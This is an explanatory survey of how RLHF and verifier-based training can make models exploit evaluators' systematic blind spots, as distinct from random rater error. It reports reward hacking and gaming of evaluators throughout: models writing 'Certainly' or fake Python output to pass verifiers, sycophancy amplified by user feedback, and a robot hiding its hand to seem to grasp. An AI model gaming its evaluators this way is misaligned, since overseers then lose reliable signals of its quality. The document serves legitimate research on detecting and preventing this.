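# Telling exploitation of evaluators' limits apart from random rater error in trained AI models

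## What are the two explanations?

Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, train them partly on approval. An evaluator scores a model's answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more common. The evaluator may be a person (a rater), another language model (a judge) or an automatic check such as software tests (a verifier). All three make mistakes, so some bad answers earn high scores. There are two broad explanations for why a trained model's bad answers win approval. The evaluator may make mistakes that follow no pattern, as anyone does when checking many answers quickly. Or training may have made the model more likely to give the kinds of bad answers the evaluator fails to catch.

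In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), a model received a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), chose between two answers to a question about it, and wrote an argument for its choice. A rater then had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. Suppose the model chooses the wrong answer but argues for it fluently, without hedging, and cites a scene that seems to fit. The rater finds the scene, has no time to check the rest of the passage, and approves the answer.

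Nobody can tell from that approval alone why the rater gave it. The rater may have misread a line, and would then have approved a clumsy version of the same wrong answer just as readily. Or the confident tone may have persuaded the rater, and the model may write that way because earlier raters rewarded it.

### How approval becomes training

The best-known method of training on approval is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow users' questions. They then collect human preferences, often by asking raters which of two responses is better, and use them to train a reward model, which predicts the raters' verdicts. Finally, the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an optimization algorithm adjusts the language model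 towards higher scores. Developers use a reward model because people are too slow and expensive to score every response in the last step.

Researchers call the model in training the policy. For any question, the policy gives each possible response some probability, and training shifts those probabilities. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the same process. The model writes responses to a prompt, OpenAI rates them using reward signals from a variety of sources, and an update makes the higher-rated ones more likely. In one April 2025 update, the signals included thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks from ChatGPT users.

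Wen and colleagues distinguish three scores: whether a response is correct, whether a rater approves it, and what reward it earns in training. Correctness is the hardest to obtain, so in practice researchers use a reference label, a verdict from a slower or stronger evaluator (such as experts without a time limit), as the best available substitute. The training reward is the easiest to obtain. A reward model learns from raters, so it inherits their weaknesses, and it can have others that no rater shares. A formula that counts the words a summary has in common with a reference summary can give high scores to text that any person would find barely readable. A claim that a model exploits its evaluator therefore has to specify which evaluator.

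How far does the loop move the policy? Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work with an idealized version in which training maximizes reward minus a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. The best possible policy then has a simple form:

new probability of a response ∝ old probability × e^(β × reward)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", and β measures how strongly training favours high-reward responses. Real training algorithms only approximate this formula, but it captures the main point that this kind of training reweights responses the starting model could already produce. A flaw becomes more common if responses with the flaw have a higher average reward weight than responses without it. In that account, optimization amplifies a bias that comes from the reward.

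### Random and systematic error

An evaluator that passes or fails each response can make two kinds of error. A false positive is a bad response that the evaluator accepts, and the false positive rate is the share of bad responses it accepts. A false negative is a good response that the evaluator rejects. False positives matter most here because they reward a model for bad responses.

The two explanations differ in the pattern of the errors. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest version of this distinction. An error is random if its probability depends only on whether the response is good or bad, and systematic if its probability also depends on some other feature of the question or the response. Its examples of systematic error include a verifier that accepts wrong numerical answers close to the right one and another that accepts anything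 containing a particular keyword.

Rater errors can be random in this sense even if they are common and mostly in one direction. A rater who passes half of all bad answers and rejects almost no good ones still makes random errors, provided that every kind of bad answer has the same chance of passing. Real raters are unlikely to err so evenly. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues warn in *Confirmation Bias* that human evaluators' biases can lead to systematic errors, and Wen and colleagues list an assertive tone, agreement with the user, and length as features that earlier research had linked to the approval of flawed responses.

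The pattern matters because a policy can learn to produce a feature, such as a more assertive tone. Random lapses in a rater's attention are, by definition, unaffected by the response, so the policy cannot learn to cause them.

### The explanations stated exactly

According to the random-error explanation, the evaluator approves the same share of every kind of bad response. The approved mistakes are then a representative sample of all the model's mistakes, and training for approval has not steered the model towards any particular kind of mistake.

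According to the exploitation explanation, the evaluator accepts some kinds of bad response more readily than others, and training has shifted the policy towards those kinds because they earned reward. Exploitation in this sense is an effect of optimization on a policy, so a weakness in the evaluator is not enough by itself.

In an invented example, a model cannot answer a question correctly, and a quarter of its wrong answers sound confident while the rest sound hesitant. Raters approve 60% of the confident answers and 10% of the hesitant ones. If the approval rate is the reward in the formula above and β is 4, the ratio of confident to hesitant answers grows by a factor of e², about 7.4, and confident answers rise from 25% of the total to 71%. Approval doubles from about 23% to 46%, although every answer is still wrong. If raters had approved all wrong answers at the same rate, the share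 of confident answers would have stayed at 25% for any value of β.

On questions that the model can sometimes get right, correct answers usually receive the most reward and become more common fastest. A model can therefore improve while exploiting its evaluators' limits. Its mistakes may become rarer while the ones that remain become harder to catch. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) worry about this second effect in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, a paper on using AI systems to do safety research. They argue that optimizing for human approval concentrates errors among those that reviewers are least likely to catch, and that this can happen without deliberate sabotage by the system.

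Exploitation requires no intention, because selection by reward is enough. In best-of-N, for example, a developer draws N responses from a model, scores them and keeps the highest-scoring one. The model never changes, so it cannot have acquired a new aim, but Shapira and colleagues prove that the procedure favours flaws that are over-represented among high-scoring responses, much as training does. The researcher Alex Turner argued more generally in the essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that reward reinforces whatever led to it, and that a system selected by training for high reward need not value or pursue reward. The further claim that some models also represent their evaluator and aim at it needs its own evidence.

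Both explanations can also be true of the same model. Tired raters make random mistakes, and the same raters may favor confident prose. The useful question is then how much of the approved error each one explains.

### Two cases that are easy to mistake for exploitation

Because exploitation combines an uneven evaluator with a policy that training has moved, something can resemble it while lacking one of the parts.

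An evaluator may have a systematic error that the model never learns to exploit. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) discusses the test suites that developers use to reward models for writing code. A thin suite, with perhaps three tests for a task, may accept a certain wrong program every time. Unlike a random flip of the verdict, this error does not average out over many attempts. Zhang calls it "a standing reward for a specific wrong program on a specific task". The model may still not learn to exploit it, because a correct program usually passes the same tests and earns the same reward, and the trick that works on one task may be useless on the next.

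In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of research on verifier errors, Gupta and Joshi (2026) call a systematic false positive exploitable when the policy can produce its trigger often enough for training to reinforce it. Some systematic errors do not meet this condition. If raters overlook more mistakes when the passage is long, their errors are systematic because they depend on a feature of the question. But the policy does not choose the passage, and if all wrong answers about a given passage are equally likely to be accepted, the policy has nothing to learn from these errors.

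The other case is a human bias that the model copied from its data. Language models begin by learning to predict human text, which contains popular errors. *AI Deception* (2023), a survey, gives the example of the belief that cracking your knuckles may lead to arthritis. *TruthfulQA* (2021), a test of such misconceptions, uses the term "imitative falsehoods" for false answers that a model gives because its training to imitate text favours them. A rater who holds the same belief will approve the answer. The model and the rater share the error because both picked it up from other people, the model before raters had rewarded any of its answers. An observer who saw only the finished model might wrongly conclude that it learned to give the false answer because raters rewarded it.

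However, if raters prefer the popular answer to the correct one, training on their approval can make a copied misconception more frequent. That increase is exploitation, even if the misconception itself is not. The trained model should therefore be compared with the same model before it was trained on rater approval, because a human-looking error in the trained model alone does little to show which explanation is right.

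### Why the difference matters in practice

When raters approve too many bad answers, the remedy depends on whether the raters are making random errors or the model is exploiting their limits.

Collecting more ratings reduces the effect of random error. Suppose each rater independently passes 30% of bad answers, whatever kind they are. A majority vote of three raters then passes about 22%, and a majority vote of nine passes about 10%. Training a reward model on ratings of many examples has a similar effect, since unrelated errors tend to cancel out.

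Now suppose that the model has drifted towards a style of wrong answer that each rater passes 70% of the time. A majority of nine raters will pass about 90% of these answers, so the extra ratings make the evaluator approve wrong answers more consistently. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post by researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, makes a related point about debate, a proposed method in which AI systems argue before a human judge. The procedure must sample enough of the judge's answers to overcome random noise, but it has to ask different questions when the judge is systematically wrong.

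An early case from robotics shows the kind of fix that exploitation needs. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot that learned from people who compared short video clips of its behaviour. The robot was supposed to grasp an object, but it placed its hand between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to grasp it. More evaluators watching the same clips would have had the same trouble judging depth. The developers instead changed what evaluators could perceive, by adding thick white lines to the scene so that depth could be judged.

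The April 2025 update to ChatGPT is a less clear example. Users in small-scale tests seemed to like the new version, and OpenAI released it. The company withdrew it within days because it flattered people and validated their doubts and anger. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes may have contributed, and that user feedback, which can favour agreeable responses, had likely amplified the shift. To the extent that this is right, feedback from ten times as many users would have measured the preference for agreeable responses more precisely without fixing the problem.

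When no better evaluator is available, the remaining option is to optimize less against the current one. Lambert notes that the reward in RLHF is at best a proxy for what developers want and that training is prone to over-optimize it, which is why developers use regularization to limit how far the policy may drift from its starting point. In the formula above, this means a smaller β. Lowering β from 4 to 1 in the invented example would reduce assured wrong answers from 71% to about 35% of the total.

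That restraint also slows the spread of correct answers. When the evaluator is merely careless, there would have been no drift to prevent, so the restraint only reduces real improvement.

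## What would each explanation lead us to observe?

A single mistake that the evaluator approves is consistent with both explanations, so a test has to look at many mistakes and at how they change during training. The two explanations differ most clearly in what they predict for the false positive rate. It should stay level as the policy trains if the evaluator's errors are random, but will usually rise if the policy is exploiting the evaluator.

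### If the mistakes are random

Let r* be 1 for a good response and 0 for a bad one. Write ρ+ for the false positive rate and ρ− for the false negative rate, the share of good responses that the evaluator rejects. If errors depend on nothing except r*, then, as Gupta and Joshi set out,

expected reward = ρ+ + (1 − ρ+ − ρ−) · r*

Suppose raters accept 30% of bad responses and reject 10% of good ones. Bad responses then earn an average reward of 0.3 and good ones 0.9, whereas a perfect evaluator would give them 0 and 1. The noise shrinks the gap from 1 to 0.6, the value of the bracket, but good responses still earn more on average. All bad responses also have the same expected reward, so the policy gains nothing by swapping one kind of mistake for another.

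Statisticians call the bracket Youden's index, or J. It matters more than ρ+ because many training algorithms only compare responses with each other. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), for example, draws several responses to one question, subtracts the group's average reward from the reward of each, and divides by the standard deviation. The subtraction removes ρ+, which every response receives, and leaves the gap. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derived what this does to p, the share of responses that are bad:

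rate of change of p = −η · (J/σ) · p²(1 − p)²

Here η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Every factor except J is positive, so the sign of J determines which way p moves. If J is above zero, bad responses die out. If J is zero, the evaluator accepts good and bad responses equally often, and p has no tendency to change. If J is below zero, the evaluator accepts bad responses more often than good ones, and training makes the model worse. Rad and colleagues saw the same turning point when they deliberately added errors to the scoring of Python programs.

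The noise slows training, sometimes a lot. With a perfect evaluator, the share of bad responses eventually shrinks in proportion to 1/t², where t is training time. If the evaluator sometimes rejects good responses, the share shrinks in proportion to 1/t, so halving it requires doubling the total training time instead of multiplying it by about 1.4.

Random error can also make the final model worse, so a disappointing final model is poor evidence of exploitation. Gupta and Joshi point out that full recovery in this analysis assumes no penalty for drifting from the starting model. In the idealized version of RLHF that includes such a penalty, training multiplies the odds of a good response over a bad one by e^(β × gap in reward). With β at 4 and half the responses good at the start, a perfect evaluator reduces the share of bad responses to about 2%, while the raters with a gap of 0.6 reduce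 it to about 8%.

The false positive rate, the share of bad responses that raters approve, is better evidence. Egashira and colleagues note that under random noise both error rates "remain constant throughout training", because each bad response has the same chance of passing however the policy changes. This rate is easy to confuse with the share of approved responses that are bad, which does change. In the example, raters accept 30% of bad responses throughout, but as bad responses drop from half of the total to 8%, their share of approved responses falls from 25% to about 3%.

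Training can also narrow the range of responses without any bias in the evaluator, so a narrower range would not be a sign of exploitation. In the analysis by Rad and colleagues, training settles on the one kind of good response that was most common at the start, even though the evaluator rewards all good responses equally. If the policy's mistakes also became less varied, an evaluator that errs at random would still accept them at the same rate as before.

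The false positive rate can rise without either random error or exploitation if the remaining wrong answers shift toward harder questions. According to *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026), noise in preference data typically depends on the prompt, and people disagree more about complex or ambiguous prompts. Suppose raters accept 10% of wrong answers to easy questions and 50% of wrong answers to hard ones. If the wrong answers are evenly split at first, the false positive rate is 30%. If training then fixes most of the easy questions, so that nine in ten remaining wrong answers are to hard ones, the rate rises to 46%. Comparing the rates question by question, or within groups of similar difficulty, removes this effect.

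### If training exploits the evaluator

The exploitation formula has a term for features of the response. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use it for the score that a language-model judge gives:

score = true quality + bias that depends on the response + noise

Training can raise the score by increasing either of the first two terms. The model cannot learn to increase the noise term if the noise is drawn independently for each rating.

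Raters who accept or reject answers can be biased in the same way. Suppose they accept 10% of plain wrong answers and 60% of polished ones. Before training, nine in ten wrong answers are plain:

0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 60% = 15%

After training, three in ten are plain:

0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 60% = 45%

The false positive rate has tripled, although the raters still accept polished and plain wrong answers at the same rates as before. The ratio of polished to plain answers has grown 21-fold, which corresponds to a β of about 6 in the idealized formula. If the raters had accepted polished and plain wrong answers alike 15% of the time, the same change in style would have left the false positive rate at 15%.

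A rise from 15% to 45% in the share of wrong answers accepted could also mean that the raters have become careless. To check, a researcher can mix answers from the starting and trained models and have the same raters judge them all without knowing which model wrote which. If the raters still accept 15% of the starting model's wrong answers but 45% of the trained model's, the answers have changed, whereas a rate of 45% for both means that the raters have become less careful. The researcher doesn't need to guess in advance that polish is the feature that matters, but does need enough wrong answers. With 100 from each model, chance alone moves the difference between the two rates by about five or six percentage points, so a 30-point difference would stand out but a five-point difference would not.

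A harder problem is that a model may make subtler mistakes simply because it has become more capable, and subtle mistakes are harder to catch even if nobody rewarded them. One control would be to train a second copy of the model on reference labels until it is about as accurate as the first. If the false positive rate rises equally in both, approval by fallible raters did not cause the increase.

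The false positive rate can rise even while the model improves. Suppose that at the start 50% of answers are correct, 45% are wrong and plain, and 5% are wrong and polished. Raters accept 90% of the correct answers and treat the others as before. With β at 4, the share of wrong answers falls to about 6%, because correct answers have the highest reward. But the polished share of wrong answers rises from 10% to almost half, which raises the false positive rate from 15% to about 33%. Wang and colleagues would not count this as reward hacking, since they require the bias to rise while true quality stays level or falls. It still counts as exploitation, because a larger share of the remaining mistakes are polished, and a researcher who tracked only overall accuracy would miss it.

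### Selecting lucky responses

The claim that a model can learn nothing from noise needs two qualifications, the first of which concerns selection. Suppose raters make random errors and accept 15% of wrong answers. A developer samples 16 wrong answers to a question, collects one verdict on each, and keeps one that passed. There is a 93% chance that at least one will pass. The kept answers look like the work of a model that nearly always gets its mistakes past the raters, but new raters would accept only 15% of them.

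If the raters prefer polish, the fresh verdicts come out differently. Polished answers are 10% of the wrong answers the developer draws but 40% of those that pass. Fresh raters with the same preference would accept about 30% of the wrong answers that passed, twice the rate for wrong answers in general, because a second rating removes the effect of luck but not the effect of a bias the new raters share.

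The same thing happens with graded scores. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) gives the standard result that the highest of 16 draws from a normal distribution averages about 1.8 standard deviations above the mean, and the highest of four about 1.0. If 16 answers are equally good and rating noise has a standard deviation of one point, the top-rated answer will seem about 1.8 points better than it is.

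When answers also differ in quality, part of the winner's lead is real. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the real fraction as the variance of quality divided by the combined variance of quality and noise, if both are normally distributed. The same calculation can include a bias term. Suppose quality has a variance of 1, and bias and noise each have a variance of 0.5. The best of 16 answers will lead the average by about 2.5 points. When similar raters score it again, the lead will shrink to about 1.9 points as the luck drops out. A perfect reference evaluator would also remove the bias, leaving a lead of 1.25 points. Without that evaluator, bias could not be told apart from quality.

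Hu and Tang show how much luck can inflate scores in practice. They studied language models that rewrite their own instructions and keep a rewrite if it scores better on a small set of test questions. With 16 questions, reused in every round, the final score exceeded accuracy on 600 fresh questions by 13 to 20 percentage points. With 256 questions, the excess was 1 to 5 points. In runs that began with an already competent instruction, scores on the 16 questions rose by 12.5 and 14.1 points on two text-classification tasks, while accuracy on fresh questions changed by −2.2 and 0.0 points.

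Scoring the first and last instructions on 64 unused questions removed the average overstatement. Individual estimates were still off by about 6 points, so the check works better across many runs than for a single one.

A check on the original evaluation also has to use a source of evidence that doesn't share its errors. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) describes an analyst who fits a model of the wrong form to unlimited data, then picks the action with the best predicted outcome. The model is very accurate overall but wrong in one small region, and the chosen action falls in that region. Refitting the model on independent data reproduces the same error. A second evaluator with the same blind spot as the first is no more useful.

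### When random mistakes become fixed

The other qualification is that a reward model can turn random rater errors into repeated ones. Raters usually judge each response in its training data only once, so the reward model has only that one judgment to learn from. If it learns an error as a preference, it will repeat the error every time the policy produces a similar response.

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024), in *Iterative Data Smoothing*, give an example with three options. The first has a true reward of 1 and the other two have 0. Raters compare the first option with the second 1,000 times but with the third only once. In the standard statistical model of such comparisons, the better option wins each one with probability e/(e + 1), or about 0.73. After 1,000 comparisons, the data will show clearly that the first option beats the second, but the single comparison with the third has a 27% chance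 of favoring the third.

If the third option never loses a comparison in the data, the usual fitting method can always improve its fit by raising that option's estimated reward, so the estimate grows without limit. The policy then converges on that option, which is worth nothing. If asked again, the raters would prefer the first option 73% of the time, but the reward model would give the same wrong answer on every query.

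So a mistake that is random in the raters can be systematic in the reward model. The policy in this example exploits the reward model rather than a weakness in human judgement.

There is some evidence that random rater error alone can make a language model's responses worse under heavy optimization. In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) used language models to simulate a pool of 13 raters and flipped 25% of its verdicts at random during training. As the policy was optimized harder against the resulting reward model, its responses improved and then got worse, as they also did with real human ratings. The decline did not appear with a single, more consistent simulated rater. Unlike that rater, the pool had both random flips and disagreement between its members. When Dubois and colleagues varied these separately, the decline was strongest with both but also seemed to be present with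 the flips alone.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* shows that with independent, well-behaved noise, true quality should keep rising whenever the reward rises, but by less than the reward indicates. A fall in true quality therefore suggests another cause. That cause may be a bias the raters share, but it may also be large errors in the fitted reward model on responses the raters seldom compared, as in the three-option example.

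A developer might not notice the problem in advance from average accuracy. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a reward model trained with 25% random labels scored 0.804 on one standard benchmark, which the paper describes as competitive with training on clean labels. With 50% random labels, it still scored 0.757. These averages reveal little about how the reward model will score the unusual responses that a policy finds under optimization pressure. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), however, adding 15% label noise to the reward model's training data lowered the reference reward for every training algorithm tested.

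Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, argue that how far a policy can safely move from its starting point grows only with the logarithm of the number of preference comparisons. They also tested noisy labels, which they drew once and held fixed, and about a third of these differed from the noiseless ones. They found a similar but less tight relationship, and suggest that the noise takes more comparisons to average out.

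Fresh human ratings are the most direct way to tell whether the reward model has learned a random error or a real bias in the raters. If people approve the policy's most frequent mistakes no more often than other mistakes, the problem lies in the reward model. Training a second reward model on new ratings should give a similar answer, since it would repeat a random error only by chance.

A second reward model trained on the old ratings is less informative, because it may learn the same rating mistakes. It can still expose errors specific to one model. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) reports that optimizing a policy against one reward model did not raise the policy's score from another trained on the same data. But some errors were common to all the reward models, and averaging their scores did not remove those errors.

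### Predictions for evaluators and limits

The remaining observations involve changing the evaluator, and for some of them the obvious prediction is not quite right.

Giving raters more time should reduce their mistakes under either explanation. To tell the two apart, we need to know whether the trained model's wrong answers were easier to approve in the first place, and whether they still are when raters have more time. If polish worked because the raters were in a hurry, enough time may remove the advantage completely. If they lack the knowledge to spot the mistake, an extra hour may change little.

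Adding raters averages out errors that are independent of each other. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, split each judge's error into a part that all the judges share and a part of its own. With n judges, the variance of the average error is

variance of the shared part + (variance of the individual part ÷ n)

If the shared and individual parts of the judges' error each have a variance of 0.5, going from one judge to nine reduces the total variance from 1 to about 0.56, and adding more judges can never bring it below 0.5. Disagreement between judges reflects only the individual part, so nine judges can agree closely and all be wrong. Afrin and Shihab prove that the shared part cannot be detected from the judges' scores alone, because adding some amount to a response's true quality and subtracting it from every judge's error leaves all the scores unchanged.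 Detecting it requires an outside measure of quality or a further assumption.

Counting mistakes may not be enough to tell exploitation from random error when one evaluator is weaker than another. Suppose a model trains with two evaluators and can tell from the prompt which one will score it. Even if both make only random errors, the weaker one has a smaller J and gives a weaker training signal, so the model may make more mistakes when that evaluator scores it. If the model is exploiting the weaker evaluator, a larger share of those mistakes should also be of the kinds that evaluator tends to miss.

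When evaluators tolerate flaws up to a limit, training can push the policy towards that limit. For example, reviewers might reject a report only if it contains more than three unsupported claims, and otherwise prefer reports that assert more. Training would then push reports towards three such claims. If the reviewers lower the limit to one, they will reject many reports at first, and further training should reduce the number of unsupported claims per report to about one. A fall alone would be weak evidence of exploitation, because a model that was learning a stricter standard without exploiting the limit would also make fewer unsupported claims. Stronger evidence would be reports clustering at or just below the old limit, and later at or just below the new one.

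| Observation | If errors are random | If training exploits the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Change over training, with the same raters and comparable questions | The false positive rate stays level, even if mistakes become rarer | The false positive rate usually rises, while raters accept the starting model's mistakes as often as before |
| Extra rater time | Approval of wrong answers falls by a similar proportion for the starting and the trained model | The trained model's wrong answers begin with an advantage and lose it only if time was what the raters lacked |
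| Extra raters | A majority rejects more mistakes of every kind, provided that each rater accepts fewer than half | Mistakes that most raters accept still pass, often more reliably than before |
| Weaker evaluators | Mistakes may be more common, but the mix of kinds is the same | The mix shifts towards mistakes that the weaker evaluator misses |
| A tightened limit | Outputs do not gather near the limit, either before or after the change | Outputs gather just inside the old limit and, after more training, just inside the new one |

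## What does training do with errors planted on purpose?

When people rate answers, nobody has a complete list of their mistakes. Researchers can avoid this problem by taking an evaluator that is always right, adding errors they choose, and training a model with the altered version. They keep the original evaluator as a reference, so they know at every step which approvals are mistakes and whether the model is getting more of them.

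### Random flips and two keywords

Egashira and colleagues trained two small models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, which a program can check exactly. Each model trained for 500 steps with a variant of GRPO. Some verifiers flipped verdicts at random. Others made a systematic error, such as rejecting correct answers that contained a common formatting mark or accepting any response that contained a certain word. The table gives each model's accuracy on 500 new sums.

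| Planted error | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts 50% of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects 50% of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers with the formatting mark | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

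Random errors mostly delayed learning. Qwen lost at most 3.4 points, but OLMo lost 13.5 points when the verifier rejected half of its correct answers.

Systematic false negatives also did little lasting damage, because the models learned to avoid them. In the most extreme test, the verifier rejected every answer written in English. Qwen switched to Chinese, while OLMo inserted repetitive English words that caused the language detector to misclassify its answers. Both then improved at arithmetic, though later than usual.

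The keyword verifiers did much more damage. A verifier that accepted half of all wrong answers left Qwen at 82.2%, while the "python" verifier, which accepted very few wrong answers at the start, left it at 0.6%. With the "python" verifier, the model wrote Python-like code and then put an arbitrary number where the output should be, rather than just adding the word to its usual answer. When the keyword was "Certainly", the model opened with it and usually did the sum correctly.

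Accuracy stalled with "Certainly" because the verifier was accepting almost every response. When all the responses to a question earn the same reward, GRPO has no differences to learn from. By then the false positive rate is close to 1 and J is close to zero.

Using the correct verifier every tenth step mostly repaired this kind of plateau. For "python", Egashira and colleagues had to use it every second step to prevent a collapse. Even then, the models usually kept producing the trigger, but alongside correct reasoning. A high false positive rate can therefore persist in a model whose answers are mostly right.

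### Why one keyword did more harm than another

Egashira and colleagues explain the difference with a quantity they call conditional advantage. An advantage is the score GRPO gives a response after comparing it with the others in its group. The conditional advantage of a trigger t is

C(t) = average advantage, under the correct verifier, of the responses that contain t

Suppose a model gives four answers to a question and only one is correct. The correct answer has an advantage of 1.5 and each wrong one has −0.5. If "Certainly" appears in the correct answer and one wrong answer, its conditional advantage (the average advantage of the answers containing it) is 0.5. If "python" appears in two wrong answers, its conditional advantage is −0.5. Rewarding "Certainly" therefore reinforces some correct answers along with wrong ones, while rewarding "python" reinforces only wrong answers.

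To test the idea, they repeated the experiment with about 60 three-word phrases, training one model for each. All the phrases appeared in 5% to 15% of the starting model's responses. Four of them show the pattern:

| Phrase the verifier always accepts | Share of responses at the start | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 72% |
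| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |

The model trained with "reason step by" ended up repeating its instructions instead of answering. "Let me verify" had almost the same conditional advantage but was half as common, and the model trained with it stopped using the phrase as correct answers became dominant. That model could have earned full marks every time by exploiting a systematic error in its verifier, but it never learned to do so.

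A trigger also has to work often enough for the model to exploit it. When "python" earned approval only 80% of the time, training slowed greatly but no longer collapsed completely. At 50%, the model did not exploit the trigger, and learning was close to normal. This is probably because correct sums always earned approval, so once the model could do most of the sums, trying to solve them earned approval more often than using the trigger.

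Some models never produce the trigger. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which had already been trained to follow instructions, never wrote "python", so the verifier with that trigger was in effect perfect for it. A verifier that accepted any response of a certain length was also hard to exploit, and its false positive rate stayed below 30% in most settings.

### How harmless is random noise?

Rad and colleagues' theory predicts that random errors only slow learning as long as J is above zero. The best-known support comes from *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, in which Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) flipped the verdicts on all responses to randomly chosen questions. With 40% of questions flipped, Qwen-2.5-7B's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, still rose from about 5% to a peak of 72.0%, compared with 75.9% without flips. At 50%, where J is zero, the model failed to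 learn.

Llama-3.1-8B did not fit the prediction. Its accuracy fell to zero with 30% of questions flipped, even though J was still 0.4. Lv and colleagues attribute this to Llama's weaker reasoning before training.

Their next experiment supports the idea that Qwen had much of its skill before this training began. They rewarded the model for phrases such as "first I need to" and never checked its answers. Accuracy peaked at 70.2%, then declined as the model's reasoning grew so long that it ran out of space to answer. If a reward that ignores correctness can work nearly as well as an accurate one, a good score under noisy rewards may be weak evidence of how well training copes with noise. Gupta and Joshi add that Qwen2.5-Math-7B can complete 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of their text, which suggests that many of them were in its training data.

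The arrangement of the flips matters too. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B to write short programs. When they flipped whole groups of responses, accuracy stayed within about two points of the noiseless result at flip rates up to 30%, but dropped substantially once the rate reached 40%. Flipping 10% of individual responses lowered accuracy by about two points with this model and about five with GLM4 9B, while flipping 10% of whole groups had almost no effect. Most of these comparisons rest on one or two training runs, but they go against the expectation of Lv and colleagues that flipping individual responses would have minimal impact on the final model.

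The way GRPO calculates advantages may explain why single flips hurt. If all eight responses to a question are correct and the verifier flips all eight rewards, the rewards are still equal and the model learns nothing from the question. If the verifier flips only one, that correct response gets an advantage of about −2.5. Individual raters' lapses are more like single flips than flips of a whole group.

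Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, object that real errors are rarely random. They replaced the reference answers to mathematics problems with wrong answers that a model had produced. They first had to clean the data, because about 16% of the answers that earlier researchers had labelled wrong were right. Accuracy on MATH-500 was 9 points lower after training on the remaining wrong answers than after training on correct ones. The model earned about two and a half times as much reward from the wrong answers as from the right ones, because they were mistakes it already tended to make.

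Like the thin test suites described earlier, each of these errors rewards a trick that works on only one question. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) similarly used the most common wrong answer among 96 responses as the reference. Llama models tended to earn high rewards in training but did worse on new questions, as if they had memorized the mistakes, while Qwen models still generalized. If human raters share such errors, the false positive rate should rise on questions used in training but not on new ones, so it is worth measuring on both.

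### Which flaw does a model exploit first?

Egashira and colleagues designed their verifier's errors, whereas Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, used judges that already had flaws and planted the bad habits in the model. Language models that grade mathematics answers sometimes accept a lone opening brace, the words "Thought process:" with nothing after them, or a bare statement that the answer is correct. Lyu and colleagues collected 14 such patterns and asked which one a model would exploit first.

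Their prediction depends on exposure, which is how often the policy produces a flawed pattern multiplied by how often the evaluator accepts it. Exposure is zero if the policy never produces the pattern or the evaluator always rejects it, even if the other rate is high.

The model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, produced the patterns by itself in only 19 of 174,760 responses. Lyu and colleagues therefore fine-tuned it on 2,000 of its own correct answers, after replacing some of them with the patterns. They trained three versions of the model, and each pattern made up 0.3% of the examples in one version, 1.2% in another and 4.0% in the third. This rotation separated how often the model wrote a pattern from how readily a judge accepted it.

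They then trained the models for 300 steps against one judge at a time, using seven judges and 36 main runs, three of them controls without planted patterns. They counted a pattern as exploited when accepted wrong answers of that kind had risen by at least five percentage points in two successive checks.

Exploitation occurred in 12 of the 36 runs. In all 12, the model first exploited the pattern with the highest exposure. That pattern had the highest false positive rate in only six of these runs, and it was the pattern the model wrote most often at the start in only two. In five runs, it ranked first on neither measure.

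The false positive rate was still informative. In 24 of the runs, Lyu and colleagues found that a randomly chosen exploited pattern had a higher exposure than a randomly chosen unexploited one 97% of the time, and a higher false positive rate 94% of the time. So a judge's false positive rates indicate fairly well which patterns are at risk, but they are worse at identifying which one will spread first.

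Six further runs tested the prediction with only two planted patterns each. In one of them, the first pattern was a claim that "advanced algorithms" had confirmed the answer. The model wrote it in 2.13% of responses and the judge accepted it 61% of the time. The second pattern was a sham explanation of why the answer was correct. The judge accepted it 90% of the time, but the model wrote it in only 0.59% of responses. Each training step used 256 responses, so the expected number of approvals per step was

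claim about algorithms: 256 × 0.0213 × 0.61 ≈ 3.3

sham explanation: 256 × 0.0059 × 0.90 ≈ 1.4

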